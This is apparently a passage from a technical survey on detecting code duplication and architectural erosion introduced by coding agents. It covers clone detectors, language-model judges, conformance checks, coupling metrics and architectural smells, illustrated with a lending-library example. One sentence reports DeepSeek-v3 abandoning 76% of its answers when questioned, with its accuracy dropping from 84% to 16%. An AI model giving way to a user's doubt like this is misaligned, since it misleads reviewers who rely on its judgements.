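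The score must exclude functions that were only moved or renamed. If an agent moves `overdue_fee` from `fees.py` to a new file, the diff shows a deletion and an addition. The "new" function is identical to one in the earlier snapshot, so their similarity is 1.0 and the pull request gets the highest possible score, although the library still has only one fee function. Renaming a function has almost the same effect. Without this exclusion, an agent that reorganized a repository could score worse than one that duplicated much of its code.

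Huang and colleagues used PyRef, which detects such changes in Python, to exclude them. Any move that PyRef misses will still look like a duplicate. The team checked ten results by hand but did not report the score's precision or recall, so it is unclear what share of high-scoring pairs are real duplicates.

### Asking a language model

A language model can also compare two functions directly. Xu and colleagues asked four models whether the two functions in each pair performed a similar task. On the Google Code Jam solutions, the models' F1 scores ranged from 84% to 99.8% before the rewrites and from 58% to 91% afterwards. All four models' scores fell less than those of any of the token, tree and graph detectors, which suggests that the models rely less on the form of the code.

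Judging whether two pieces of code perform a similar task is much easier than judging whether they return the same output for every input. *EquiBench* tested 17 models on versions of the harder question, and the best, OpenAI's o3-mini, was right 78.0% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. The models tended to call heavily restructured programs different even when they were equivalent. These models date from early 2025, and current ones are much better at programming, so the best accuracy possible now is probably well above 78%.

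Agreement with people can also be a misleading measure. Krinke and Ragkhitwetsagul compared GPT-4o's judgements of 406 pairs of Java functions with their own, which matched on 394 pairs, or 97%. But they judged only 27 of the pairs to be clones, and the model identified 18 of those, so most of the agreement was on non-clones. They changed their own answers after two of the twelve disagreements, so the model was sometimes right when they were not.

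When Liang and colleagues questioned DeepSeek-v3's answers in the same conversation, the model changed 76% of them, and its accuracy dropped from 84% to 16%. A reviewer who asks "Are you sure?" may therefore get a worse answer.

Asking a model about every pair of functions in a large project would cost too much. A sensible approach would be to use embeddings to find the existing functions nearest to each new one, and ask the model about only those. A pull request with five new functions and ten neighbours for each would need 50 judgements. The most likely duplicates could then be checked by running them.

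### Three hard cases

Suppose an agent writes `if late <= 1` in `late_charge` instead of `if late <= 0`. The function now differs from `overdue_fee` only for a book that is exactly one day late. If a tester picks 16 late periods at random from 1 to 100 days, the chance that none of them is one day is 0.99¹⁶, or 85%. If the tester picks that value once, 15 of the 16 outputs still match, well above HyClone's 80% threshold. A model that chooses inputs deliberately might test the boundary more often than a random generator.

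This tolerance is a flaw for a reviewer who wants to replace one function with the other and needs to know about the difference. For finding duplicates, reporting the pair is better because the library now has two fee rules that disagree. The desk would charge 25 cents for a book one day late, while the email would show no fee.

The other two cases involve pairs that look like duplicates but may not be:

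```python
def is_overdue(due, today):      # one operator apart
    return today > due

def is_on_time(due, today):
    return today <= due

def archive(source, target):     # the same library call
    shutil.copyfile(source, target)

def back_up(path, destination):
    shutil.copyfile(path, destination)
```

`is_overdue` and `is_on_time` never return the same answer, so running them once is enough to tell them apart. Embeddings are poor at detecting such differences. *ExecRetrieval* (Kapoor and Khan, 2026) tested whether embedding models could find the correct code for descriptions of 939 Python functions. The best model ranked the correct function first 99.3% of the time when the collection contained no faulty variants of it. This fell to 67.8% with one variant, which differed by a single edit, and to 33.1% with up to four. Changed comparisons, such as `>` in place of `>=`, were the most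 deceptive edits. The models matched descriptions to code rather than code to code, but the results suggest that changing one operator barely changes a function's embedding.

*Residual Risk Assessment in Benign Code* (2026) found a similar result when comparing code with code. Functions with a security flaw and their corrected versions typically had cosine similarities of 0.97 to 0.99. Additional training may help. *Large Language Models for Multi-Lingual Equivalent Mutant Detection* (2026) tested methods for judging whether a small edit changes a program's behaviour, and embeddings fine-tuned for this task did better than untuned embeddings or prompting.

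`archive` and `back_up` do the same thing, so any of the four methods could reasonably report them. But in *Detecting Semantic Clones of Unseen Functionality*, Kitsios, Sovrano and colleagues (2025) count two functions as clones only if the shared task is complex enough that a developer would rather reuse the code than write it again, which excludes a single library call. Huang and colleagues infer that people and agents both produce some similar code because of library calls and common patterns.

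A minimum length would exclude most such wrappers, but it would also exclude the three-line `overdue_fee`, which contains the library's decision about what to charge. `archive` contains almost nothing that could become inconsistent, though if it also limited file size, a second version without the limit would be a problem. Length is a poor guide to whether a duplicate matters, and a language model that reads the code might judge this better.

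### Flawed labels and unfamiliar code

Much of the reported accuracy on Type-4 clones was measured on BigCloneBench, and Krinke and Ragkhitwetsagul argue that its labels are unsuitable for measuring it. The labels are based on checks of individual functions, not pairs, and a function could qualify for a task that was only a minor part of what it did. For example, a function that uploads a file to a server counts under both "Copy File" and "Connect to FTP Server". Some labels are also wrong. Two functions are labelled "Transpose a Matrix", but one computes distances between points and the other generates a random graph.

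Krinke and Ragkhitwetsagul checked 406 of the least textually similar pairs by hand, counting a pair as a clone only if both functions had the same main purpose. They estimate that 93.9% of such pairs are mislabelled as clones, or 84.4% if every pair they initially disagreed on is counted as a real clone. They also reviewed 179 papers that used the benchmark and judged that the problem could affect the results of 128.

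Given this criticism, a neural detector with a high score may have learned the benchmark's quirks, and the near-zero recall of text-based tools on these pairs may be partly due to faulty labels. Those labels could also help explain why the four prompted models in Xu and colleagues' study scored only 30% to 55% on BigCloneBench.

The 93.9% figure depends on requiring clones to share a main purpose. That is a reasonable standard for Type-4 clones, but it leaves out some duplication that matters to maintainers. If the agent had calculated the fee inside `reminder_text` instead of writing `late_charge`, that function's main purpose would still be to compose an email. The library would still have two fee rules, and a detector that compares whole functions could easily miss the second.

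Detectors also lose accuracy on tasks that were not in their training data. In the usual evaluation, researchers split pairs at random, so a detector tested on Fibonacci functions has already seen other Fibonacci functions. Kitsios and colleagues instead tested detectors on tasks left out of training. CodeBERT's F1 score fell from a published 95.0% to an average of 85.5% when they left out one task at a time, and to 65.7% when they trained it on BigCloneBench and tested it on a different dataset. The F1 scores of three specially trained detectors fell by an average of 31% when the detectors were trained on one dataset and tested on the other. Some of these tests used BigCloneBench labels, so the exact scores are uncertain.

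Unfamiliar tasks are normal in practice. The training sets that Kitsios and colleagues discuss cover between 10 and 104 tasks, and a lending library's fee rule is unlikely to be one of them. The performance of general language models (GPT-4o and others of its generation) fell less on new tasks, by an average of 3%, but their F1 scores were only 59% to 68%.

Xu and colleagues' token, tree and graph detectors showed a similar weakness in the rewriting experiment. Of the 25 results that started above 90%, 21 fell by at least ten percentage points after the rewrites. A published score above 90% is therefore weak evidence that a detector will find an agent's reimplementations in a particular project. A more direct test would be to have an agent rewrite some of that project's functions from descriptions alone, add the new versions to the code, and count how many the detector finds.

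## Checking whether code follows its intended architecture

A good clone detector might find the library's second fee function, but it would not detect that `reminders.py` now imports storage code. Detecting that import requires conformance checking, which needs a written description of the intended architecture. Many projects don't have one, so researchers who study large numbers of projects tend to use measures that need only the dependency graph, which shows the modules and the dependencies between them.

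### Reflexion models

*Software Reflexion Models* (Murphy, Notkin and Sullivan, 1995) describes a way to compare a sketch of a program with its code. The method takes three inputs: a high-level model (the boxes and arrows an engineer might draw on a whiteboard), a list of dependencies extracted from the code, and a map that assigns pieces of code to boxes. *Live Architecture Models for Cloud-Native Architecture-as-Code* (2026) applies the same idea to running cloud systems and treats the 1995 method as the foundational example of conformance checking.

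Suppose the library's designers draw four boxes. Reminders and Fees together make up the domain package.

```
Interface → Reminders
Interface → Fees
Interface → Storage
Reminders → Fees
```

No arrow runs from Reminders or Fees to Storage, because domain code must not import storage. The last arrow is there because the designers expect any reminder that mentions a fee to get it from the fee rules. The map needs only four lines:

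```
interface/*          → Interface
domain/reminders.py  → Reminders
domain/fees.py       → Fees
storage/*            → Storage
```

The interface package has two files, `desk.py` for returns at the desk and `emails.py` for sending reminders. After the agent's change, a tool that reads import statements finds five dependencies:

```
interface/desk.py    → domain/fees.py
interface/desk.py    → storage/database.py
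interface/emails.py  → domain/reminders.py
interface/emails.py  → storage/database.py
domain/reminders.py  → storage/database.py
```

The tool replaces each file with its box. If H is the set of arrows the designers drew and M is the set found in the code, then

convergences = H ∩ M (drawn and found)
divergences = M \ H (found but not drawn)
absences = H \ M (drawn but not found)

| Dependency | Drawn | Imports found | Result |
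|---|---|---|---|
| Interface → Reminders | yes | 1 | convergence |
| Interface → Fees | yes | 1 | convergence |
| Interface → Storage | yes | 2 | convergence |
| Reminders → Storage | no | 1 | divergence |
| Reminders → Fees | yes | 0 | absence |

The divergence is the forbidden import. The absence is a sign of the duplicate function, since the email now includes a fee but the reminder code doesn't use the fee rules. It is weak evidence because it was already there before the change, when reminders did not mention fees. Many teams also draw an arrow to mean "may use" rather than "uses", in which case an absence is no cause for concern.

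A divergence is not always a fault either. Murphy and colleagues describe a developer who knew Unix well and wanted to understand the memory system of NetBSD, a Unix variant with about 250,000 lines of code. The developer sketched how such systems usually work and compared the sketch with over 15,000 calls between functions. In one divergence, the file system called the pager, the code that moves data between memory and disk. The developer concluded that this divergence came from deliberate optimizations, which the sketch had left out.

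The same method can check whether code follows its design. When Murphy and colleagues compared a program-restructuring tool with its layered design, they found a few modules that broke the layering. A 6,000-line subsystem at an industrial partner matched its design documents completely.

The map can take much more work than the drawing. The NetBSD developer, who cared about only one part of the system, needed only seven lines. A Microsoft engineer preparing to restructure Excel, which then had over a million lines of code, wrote almost 1,000 entries in four weeks. Mistakes in the map can also hide violations. If somebody assigned `reminders.py` to Interface, the forbidden import would count as a convergence.

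Researchers have tried to automate this step. *To Automatically Map Source Code Entities to Architectural Modules with Naive Bayes* (2021) starts with some code that a person has mapped and uses a statistical classifier to map the rest. One of its examples is JabRef, a reference manager with six modules and thirteen allowed dependencies, where the classifier has to place the class `StringChange` in either the user interface or the program's logic. *Discovering the Relation Between Architectural Models and Reference Architectures* (2026) also tries to produce the map, and notes that conformance checkers generally need one to be supplied.

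### Dependency rules as tests and matrices

A team that cares about one rule can write it as an automated test without drawing the whole design. In ArchUnit, a testing library for Java, the lending library's rule would look like this:

```java
noClasses().that().resideInAPackage("..domain..")
    .should().dependOnClassesThat().resideInAPackage("..storage..");
```

The library's program is in Python, where a short test can use the language's own parser:

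```python
# tests/test_architecture.py
import ast
from pathlib import Path

def imported_packages(path):
    names = set()
    for node in ast.walk(ast.parse(path.read_text())):
        if isinstance(node, ast.Import):
            names |= {alias.name.split(".")[0] for alias in node.names}
        elif isinstance(node, ast.ImportFrom) and node.level == 0:
            names.add(node.module.split(".")[0])
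    return names

def test_domain_does_not_import_storage():
    for path in Path("domain").rglob("*.py"):
        assert "storage" not in imported_packages(path), path
```

The test lists the packages that each domain file imports and fails if storage is among them. It would have passed before the agent's change and failed afterwards, with the path of `reminders.py` in the error message. The agent could not have passed every test with the import in place.

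The test only covers direct imports. If the agent had put its database query in a new package called `helpers` and imported that from `reminders.py`, the test would have passed. Import Linter, a Python tool that checks import rules, can follow chains of imports. A reflexion model would also miss the new package until somebody added it to the map. For this reason, the tools that Murphy and colleagues built let engineers list the code that the map leaves out.

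Such a rule is easy to get wrong, as Ghimire and Damian (2026) found in *Does the Agent's Map Match the Territory?* They collected rules from context files, the text files in which developers give a coding agent standing instructions about a project. A keyword search found 1,645 candidate sentences, of which 357 stated dependency rules and 176 were specific enough to check. Those 176 sentences contained 184 rules, since some stated more than one. A language model turned each rule into a list of folders and forbidden imports, a person reviewed the list, and an ordinary program checked the code against it.

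The program flagged 51 rules as already broken when they were written. Ghimire and Damian confirmed 33 of these, so about a third were false alarms, mostly because the structured rule did not match the original sentence or left out an exception. They also examined 40 rules that the program had found intact, and it had missed a violation in 5 of them.

In 26 of the 33 confirmed cases, all the offending imports were older than the project's first context file. Some of the rules described a design that the team was still working towards. One rule barred agents from importing a user-interface library that the team was removing, and the code contained 132 such imports when the rule appeared. A test of that rule would fail for months, but a team can record the existing violations as exceptions so that the test fails only on new ones.

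A dependency structure matrix shows the same information in a table. *Exploring the Structure of Complex Software Designs* (MacCormack, Rusnak and Baldwin, 2005) used such matrices to compare the designs of different programs. In the matrix below, a 1 means the module in that row depends on the module in that column, and the asterisk marks the agent's import.

| | desk | emails | reminders | fees | database |
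|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **desk** | · | | | 1 | 1 |
| **emails** | | · | 1 | | 1 |
| **reminders** | | | · | | 1* |
| **fees** | | | | · | |
| **database** | | | | | · |

The modules are ordered from the top layer to the bottom, so a lower layer's dependency on a higher one would appear below the diagonal. No dependencies appear there, so the program looks neatly layered despite the forbidden import. To reveal the fault, the designers have to mark the cells their rule forbids, which are those in the `database` column for `reminders` and `fees`. The same matrix would contain no fault in a project that lets domain code use storage.

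### Dependencies that static analysis misses

All these checks need a complete list of dependencies, and most tools build it by static analysis, which reads the code without running it. *The accuracy of dependency analysis in static architecture compliance checking* (2017) tested ten conformance checkers on Java code with 34 types of dependency. On average, they reported 77% of the dependencies in the test code and 72% of those within one module of FreeMind, an open-source program. Accuracy varied widely between tools, and ten of the 34 types were hard to detect. A tool can therefore report no violations because it missed the dependencies that cause them.

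These tools miss some dependencies, such as those created through reflection, which lets a program look up code by name while it runs. If domain code called `importlib.import_module("storage.database")`, the Python test above would find no import statement. *Static Code Analysis of Multilanguage Software Systems* (2019) reports that its dependency extractor misses dependencies created through Java reflection.

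With dependency injection, one part of a program passes another the objects it needs. `emails.py` could pass a database object to `reminder_text`, which would get the due date from it. `reminders.py` would then import nothing from storage but would still query the database. Whether this breaks the library's rule is debatable. A reviewer might accept it because programmers could test the reminders with a simple stand-in for the database, which is one of the two reasons for the rule.

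Static checks can fail entirely on systems that make most of their connections at run time. *Introduction of Static Quality Analysis in Small and Medium-Sized Software Enterprises* (2016) describes a system that selected its components this way. The tools found no static dependencies between the components and ignored the extra configuration files, so the researchers could not check conformance. They could not check two other systems either, because neither had a written architecture.

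Two parts of a program can also depend on each other through a shared database table. Suppose `reminders.py` opened the library's database file with Python's built-in `sqlite3` module and read the table of loans. Renaming a column could then break the reminders, although no import connects them to the storage package. A second rule, against importing `sqlite3` in domain code, would catch this case. Murphy and colleagues encountered a similar problem with shared data in memory. The engineers studying NetBSD and Excel both started with a list of calls and later added references to global data, because calls alone left out part of the structure they needed to understand.

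The problem is worse in microservice applications, which consist of small programs, called services, that communicate over a network. *Comparison of Static Analysis Architecture Recovery Tools for Microservice Applications* (2024) examined nine tools that try to reconstruct the structure of such applications. Of the eight that look for connections between services, only three were even somewhat effective at finding them. Recording an application's behaviour as it runs can reveal some of the missing connections, but only those used during the recorded run.

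### Checking written decisions with language models

Some design decisions, such as "all fees come from one function", cannot be expressed as a list of forbidden imports. Teams sometimes write these down in architectural decision records, short documents that give a decision, its context and its expected consequences. In *Evaluating Large Language Models for Detecting Architectural Decision Violations*, Su, Bakhtin and colleagues (2026) tested whether language models could tell if code followed such decisions.

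They took 980 records from 109 open-source projects, which yielded 1,317 decisions after they removed those with a status such as draft, rejected or superseded. For each decision, a program retrieved the five code snippets whose embeddings were closest to its text. The model Marco-o1 then chose one of three labels. "Compliant" meant that the snippets clearly showed the decision in effect, and "not compliant" meant that they contradicted it or showed no trace of it. The third label was for decisions that can't be checked in code, such as those about costs or working practices. Three other models gave their own labels after seeing Marco-o1's answer, so the high agreement among the four is not very informative.

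People checked a sample of 305 decisions. Marco-o1 was right on 91.1% of them and Llama 3.1, the least accurate of the four models, on 82.9%:

| Correct label | Decisions | Marco-o1 precision | Marco-o1 recall | Llama 3.1 precision | Llama 3.1 recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compliant | 179 | 90% | 100% | 98% | 79% |
| Not compliant | 65 | 93% | 88% | 87% | 85% |
| Code cannot settle it | 61 | 93% | 69% | 58% | 92% |

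Marco-o1 found 57 of the 65 non-compliant decisions and raised only four false alarms. It was worse at identifying decisions it had too little information to judge. It labelled 20 decisions compliant that were either non-compliant or impossible to judge from the code.

These results are encouraging, but they don't measure how often the method detects architectural violations, because "not compliant" also includes decisions that nobody had implemented yet and decisions for which the search retrieved the wrong code. The method is also poorly suited to checking prohibitions. Five snippets can show that the library has a fee function, but confirming that no domain file imports storage requires checking every domain file. The short Python test does this with less computation.

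Of the 92 sampled decisions that models misjudged, 42% concerned infrastructure and deployment, such as how to configure cloud services. The models received only source code, which may explain many of these errors. Another 17% concerned how parts of the system interact.

All four models were small (7.6 to 14.8 billion parameters), and current models are far more capable. A modern agent can also search the repository instead of relying on five snippets. It would probably misread fewer decisions and find more of the relevant code, but it still could not judge a decision that depends on information outside the repository.

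### Coupling and instability

Without a stated design, a tool can still measure how tightly a program's parts depend on one another. Martin (1994), in *OO Design Quality Metrics*, argued that parts of a program have to depend on one another to work together, so some forms of dependency must be desirable and others undesirable. His measures count dependencies in each direction. A package's afferent coupling, Ca, is the number of packages that depend on it, and its efferent coupling, Ce, is the number that it depends on. Its instability is

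I = Ce ÷ (Ca + Ce).

Instability (I) ranges from 0 to 1. A package with I = 0 depends on no other package, so changes elsewhere don't require it to change. A package with I = 1 depends on others and has no dependents. Instability describes a package's place in the dependency graph, not how often programmers edit it.

In the lending library, the agent's import changes the instability of one package:

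| Package | Ca before | Ce before | I before | Ca after | Ce after | I after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| interface | 0 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| domain | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0.5 |
| storage | 1 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 0 | 0 |

A reviewer might notice that the domain package's instability rises from 0 to 0.5, but it would rise by the same amount if domain code imported a harmless package of date functions. The forbidden import also follows Martin's usual advice that dependencies should point towards more stable packages, since storage has an instability of 0.

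### Architectural smells

An architectural smell is a suspect pattern in the dependency graph. Arcan, a tool that many researchers use, builds the graph from source code and looks for such patterns. Sas, Avgeriou and Uyumaz (2022), in *On the evolution and impact of Architectural Smells*, set out its rules for four of them:

| Smell | What Arcan looks for |
|---|---|
| Cyclic dependency | Components that depend on each other in a loop, directly or through others |
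| Unstable dependency | A package that depends on a significant share of packages less stable than itself, with a threshold of 30% |
| Hub-like dependency | A component with more incoming and outgoing dependencies than the system's median, where the two numbers differ by less than a quarter of their total |
| God component | A package with far more lines of code than others in the system |

A package counts as a hub if its numbers of incoming and outgoing dependencies are both above the median and differ by less than a quarter of their total. For example, a package with nine incoming and seven outgoing dependencies has a difference of two, which is less than a quarter of 16, so it is a hub if both numbers are above the median. A utility package with fifteen incoming dependencies and one outgoing also has 16 in total, but it is not a hub because the difference is 14.

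Each smell can make a program harder to change. A cycle can force programmers to recompile, test or release parts they did not touch. A hub is hard to change because many components depend on it, and changes in the many components it depends on can force it to change too. God components tend to grow through many small additions until they are so hard to understand that nobody wants to reuse them.

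The agent's change to the lending library produces none of the four. It creates no cycle, the dependency it adds points towards a more stable package, and the domain package is neither large nor unusually connected. Adjusting the thresholds would not help much, because a project whose designers let domain code use storage could have exactly the same graph and still follow its intended architecture. Nothing computed from the graph alone can distinguish the two projects.

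Code can also follow its intended architecture and still contain a smell, because designers sometimes choose a structure that counts as one. A program might route all its messages through one central dispatcher, which Arcan could well report as a hub. Sas and colleagues adopt a definition of smells as commonly used decisions that harm quality and are "not always intentional", which implies that some are intentional. The dispatcher's designers may have decided that its benefits outweighed the harm to quality.

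Smell counts can also jump after a small change. *Towards Anticipation of Architectural Smells using Link Prediction Techniques* (2018) describes a case in the database program Apache Derby, where two added dependencies turned one package into a hub between versions 10.5.3.0 and 10.6.1.0. The rule compares each package with the system's median, so a package can also become a hub when only other packages change.

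Each type of smell is worth looking at separately. In the Java projects that Larsen and Moghaddam (2026) studied in *Mining Architectural Quality Under Agentic AI Adoption*, the average snapshot had 333 cyclic dependencies and fewer than ten of any other type, so a total for those projects is almost entirely a count of cycles.

### Propagation cost

Instability and the hub rule consider only direct dependencies, but a change can spread further. If `emails` depends on `reminders` and `reminders` depends on `fees`, a change to `fees` may affect both of the others. Propagation cost is the share of modules that a change to a randomly chosen module could affect, on average, including the module itself:

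propagation cost = number of pairs (i, j) where i depends on j, directly or indirectly, or i = j ÷ n²

A program can find indirect dependencies between modules by multiplying the structure matrix by itself, as the blog post *Empirical evidence for code modularity* explains in its account of work by MacCormack and colleagues. The first multiplication finds pairs of modules that are two steps apart, and further multiplications find longer chains.

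Before the agent's change, the library's five modules have four dependencies between them. A change to `database` could affect three modules (`desk`, `emails` and `database` itself). A change to `fees` could affect two (`desk` and `fees`), as could a change to `reminders` (`emails` and `reminders`). A change to `desk` or `emails` could affect only that module. The total is 3 + 2 + 2 + 1 + 1 = 9, so the propagation cost is 9/25, or 36%.

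The agent's import adds one pair, because a change to `database` could now affect `reminders` too. The cost rises to 10/25, or 40%. Other single additions to the original program would have had different effects:

| Added dependency | Allowed by the design | Creates a cycle | Propagation cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | – | no | 36% |
| reminders → database | no | no | 40% |
| reminders → fees | yes | no | 44% |
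| database → emails | no | yes | 52% |

The third row shows the change the agent should have made, in which `reminder_text` calls the existing fee function. It has a higher propagation cost than the agent's version because a change to `fees` can now reach `reminders` and, through it, `emails`. The library wants this because a lower charge at the desk should also appear in the email. Copying code avoids the dependency that calling it would create, so an agent that duplicates functions can make a program look less coupled. Coupling measures are therefore risky to use without also measuring duplication.

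Adding one dependency changes propagation cost a lot in a program with five modules but may hardly change it in a large one. With 1,000 modules there are a million possible pairs, so an edge that adds one pair raises propagation cost by 0.0001 percentage points. But an edge from a module with 199 direct or indirect dependents to one that depends on 299 others could add up to 200 × 300 = 60,000 pairs, or six percentage points. Propagation cost is good at detecting edges of this kind, whether or not the design allows them.

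### How well researchers have validated the measures

Two literature reviews list the measures in use, but neither ranks them by how well they predict harm. In their 2025 review, Ahmad and colleagues counted 54 metrics and 31 measurement techniques. Most concerned structure, such as coupling and smells. They also summarize an earlier review, a 2022 study of erosion metrics that called for more research on how those metrics work.

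A larger 2026 review by Ahmad and colleagues covers 284 studies and 357 metrics. Dependency and modularity metrics appear in 28.9% of the studies, coupling metrics in 19.7% and smell metrics in 14.4%. Techniques that check code against rules or constraints appear in 17.3%, and techniques that follow a program's history appear in only 12.0%, although erosion happens over time. The percentages are approximate because language models extracted the data. Individual models were right about metrics in only 73% to 77% of a checked sample, though people corrected some of the errors. More importantly, a measure can be popular because it is easy to compute, so the percentages don't show how well each measure detects erosion.

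Sas and colleagues report that earlier tests put Arcan's precision between 70% and 100%, but precision doesn't measure how many smells the tool misses. They also tracked smells through more than 30 releases of each of nine projects at ASML, a maker of chip-manufacturing machines, and interviewed 12 of its engineers and architects. The smells tended to spread to more components over time. The interviewees associated them with frequent changes, severe bugs and changes that spread to other components. Because the interviewees knew the code, their views are useful evidence that the smells reflect real maintenance problems. However, the study covers only one company, and the interviewees had seen the smell results before they gave their views.

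*Architecture Smells vs. Concurrency Bugs* (2023) found no link between architecture smells and concurrency bugs, which arise when parts of a program run at the same time.

*A Methodology for Operationalizing Enterprise IT Architecture and Evaluating Enterprise IT Modifiability* (Lagerström, MacCormack and colleagues, 2019) used structure matrices to study software applications within firms and found that tightly coupled applications cost significantly more to change. This supports the general idea behind propagation cost, but the study analyzed whole applications, so it gives little guidance on how much a single new import matters.

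Validating a conformance check means confirming that the rule is current and that the tool has read the code correctly. If both are true, a divergence is a violation by definition, and no correlation with bugs is needed to establish it, though the violation may be harmless. The main obstacle is that few projects state rules that a tool can check. Ghimire and Damian found checkable dependency rules in only 115 of 3,346 projects, even though all 3,346 had a file of instructions for coding agents. Larsen and Moghaddam used smells per thousand lines of code as a proxy for erosion, because measuring it directly requires an intended architecture, which open-source projects rarely provide at scale.

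## When a rise in clones shows that an agent eroded a design

Suppose the library's project starts using a coding agent in January, and by July NiCad reports many more clones than before. It is tempting to conclude that the agent has eroded the design. That conclusion depends on four premises:

1. The detector found real clones.
2. The clones harm the design.
3. The agent introduced them.
4. A person doing the same work would have introduced fewer.

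Not every decision needs all four. A manager deciding whether agents should write the code at all needs to compare the agent with people, but a reviewer reading a single pull request doesn't, because a second fee function is worth removing whoever wrote it.

### Real clones and false reports

When the minimum clone length is low, false reports can outnumber real clones. In *“Cloning considered harmful” considered harmful*, Kapser and Godfrey (2008) ran a token-based detector on the Apache web server and the Gnumeric spreadsheet and checked random samples of its reports by hand. With a minimum of 30 tokens, 41% of the Apache reports and 69% of the Gnumeric reports were false. With a minimum of 60 tokens, the figures were 7% and 29%. Gnumeric has many similar series of lines that convert spreadsheet cells to numbers, and the detector often wrongly reported these as clones.

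NiCad did much better on agents' pull requests, where Uchoa and colleagues judged 94% of a sample of its reports to be real clones. But high overall precision doesn't guarantee that a measured rise is real. The percentage increase is correct if the same share of reports is false before and after the agent arrives, but it may be wrong if the agent changes the mix of code. For example, tests caused many of SourcererCC's false reports, so a project whose agent writes a lot of tests might have more clone reports for that reason alone. Researchers could test for this by checking a sample of reports from before adoption and another from after.

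Clone counts also depend on whether the same code is counted again in each commit. Uchoa and colleagues ran NiCad on every commit in a pull request, and the same code often turned up in several commits. Grouping identical code together reduced their count from 28,425 clones to 2,910. An agent that makes many small commits could therefore seem to produce more clones than one that commits once.

### Evidence that clones cause faults

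The usual worry about clones is that somebody will correct one copy and forget the others. In *Do Code Clones Matter?*, Juergens, Deissenboeck and colleagues (2009) looked for such cases in five programs: three C# systems at a reinsurance company, a Cobol system at a life insurer and an open-source Java program. They searched for groups of clones whose copies differed in more than names and values, then asked each program's developers whether the difference was deliberate and, if not, whether it was a fault.

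| | Clone groups |
|---|---|
| All groups | 1,427 |
| Copies differ | 724 |
| Developers had not intended the difference | 203 |
| The difference is a fault | 107 |

About half of the accidental differences were faults. Of the 107 faults, 17 could crash the program or lose data, 44 caused behaviour that users could see, and 46 had effects that users would not notice. In one case, only one of the two copies checked for a missing value before using it.

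These results show that clones can hide faults in programs that companies already use, but they are weaker evidence that cloned code is worse than other code. Juergens and colleagues found an average of 48 faults per thousand lines in the parts where copies differed, which is near the top of the range they gave as typical for software, 0.1 to 50. They could not compare this average with the fault rate in the rest of the same programs because the companies' fault records were incomplete.

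Studies of reported bugs find a weaker link between clones and faults. In *On the Relationship of Inconsistent Software Clones and Faults*, Wagner, Abdulkhaleq and colleagues (2016) linked clones to bug reports in three industrial Java systems. They found documented faults in 17% of Type-3 clones, and for half of those faults, developers had fixed every copy. They also cite Rahman, Bird and Devanbu, who found that most bugs were not significantly associated with clones, and Bettenburg and colleagues, who judged that only 1% to 4% of inconsistent changes introduced a fault. Wagner and colleagues conclude that Type-3 clones do not seem more fault-prone than other code overall.

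Both sets of results could be right if clones hide some faults but most bugs have other causes. Asking developers about each difference can reveal faults that nobody has reported, while bug reports include the many faults unrelated to copying.

Awareness may also explain part of the variation, since developers are probably less likely to overlook a copy they know about. The maintainers of the Cobol system routinely searched for other copies before changing anything. The share of accidental differences there was 10% in the study, compared with 29% to 37% in the other four programs. The 10% is uncertain because the developers rated only 68 of that system's 151 groups.

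One reason to worry about agents is that an agent that writes `late_charge` without having read `overdue_fee` creates a duplicate that nobody knows about. On the other hand, an agent asked to change the fee could search for every place that calculates one, probably more thoroughly than a person would. If agents do this reliably, duplicates will become easier to maintain. Neither study measured this. Both looked at fairly long copies with similar text, so their fault rates may not apply to short functions or to Type-4 clones.

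### Clones that maintainers may want to keep

Kapser and Godfrey dispute the general view that cloning is bad. They rated each real clone in their samples by its likely effect on maintenance:

| Program and minimum length | Real clones | Good | Harmful |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apache, 30 tokens | 59 | 71% | 14% |
| Apache, 60 tokens | 93 | 42% | 39% |
| Gnumeric, 30 tokens | 70 | 33% | 57% |
| Gnumeric, 60 tokens | 71 | 58% | 42% |

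They rated the rest as neutral. They write in their abstract that "as many as 71%" of clones could be beneficial, but that is the highest of four quite different figures. They also relied on their own judgement for the ratings, and the programs' developers might have disagreed. Still, the table is good evidence that a raw clone count includes copies worth keeping as well as ones worth removing.

Kapser and Godfrey's criteria are probably more useful than their percentages. If the copies depend on the same requirement, a change to one will usually require a change to the other, and the clone is likely to be harmful. If each copy deals with a different outside system, the copies can change separately. For example, Apache has similar code for different operating systems, and Kapser and Godfrey rated all 19 such clones in their samples as good. They also considered how complicated a shared version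 would be and whether it would make the code harder to understand.

By these criteria, `late_charge` is harmful, because it depends on the same requirement as `overdue_fee` and a simple shared version already exists.

### Two services with separate copies

Removing a clone can damage the design. Suppose the library splits its program into two services, one for the desk and one for emails. Different teams maintain the services and release them on separate schedules. Each service has its own copy of a 40-line function that retries failed network requests, so a detector reports 80 duplicated lines. To remove the clone, the teams could move the function to a package that both services import.

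| | Separate copies | Shared package |
|---|---|---|
| Duplicated lines | 80 | 0 |
| Dependencies on the shared package | 0 | 2 |
| Services to retest after a change | 1 | 2 |

Suppose the desk team wants the function to time out after two seconds, because a borrower is waiting at the counter. If each team has its own copy, the desk team can edit its own, but with a shared package it has to add an option or persuade the email team to accept the same limit. Each team also has to retest its service when the other changes the package.

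Real projects face the same trade-off. Kapser and Godfrey cite work by Rajapakse and colleagues, who greatly reduced duplication in a web application and found that a single change then required testing a much larger part of it. Kapser and Godfrey also cite Cordy's account of financial institutions, which often copy code so that an error in a new version affects only one system. An agent told to reduce duplication could merge such copies, which would lower the clone count but erode the architecture by connecting two services that the designers wanted to keep separate.

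However, separate copies do not always make services independent. Suppose the copied function calculates the overdue fee. Neither service imports anything from the other, but they still have to charge the same amount, so both teams must update their copies when the fee changes. It would be better for one service to calculate the fee and send the result to the other.

A practical test is whether the library would ever want the two copies to behave differently. It might want that for retries, but not for fees. In *Sometimes, cloning is a sound design decision!*, Godfrey and Kapser (2021) recommend considering the developer's intent, the likely risk and the ways to reduce it before removing a clone. Intent is hard to establish when an agent left no explanation, so a reviewer may have to rely on what the project's owners want. That is much easier to determine if there is a written rule, such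 as "services must not share code".

### Bad code and eroded architecture

A clone can make code harder to maintain without changing the dependencies between its parts. For *On the correlation between Architectural Smells and Static Analysis Warnings*, Esposito, Robredo and colleagues (2024) ran four tools that warn about suspect code, including SonarQube, on 103 Java projects and used Arcan to find architectural smells (cyclic dependencies, unstable dependencies and hubs). The overall correlation between warnings and smells was weak to moderate, and 33.79% of the warnings never occurred together with a smell.

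The study covers warnings in general and doesn't report on clones separately, so it supports only the broad point that more problems in the code don't necessarily mean a worse dependency structure. It also doesn't show that the other two thirds of the warnings led to smells, since a large package is likely to have more warnings and more smells.

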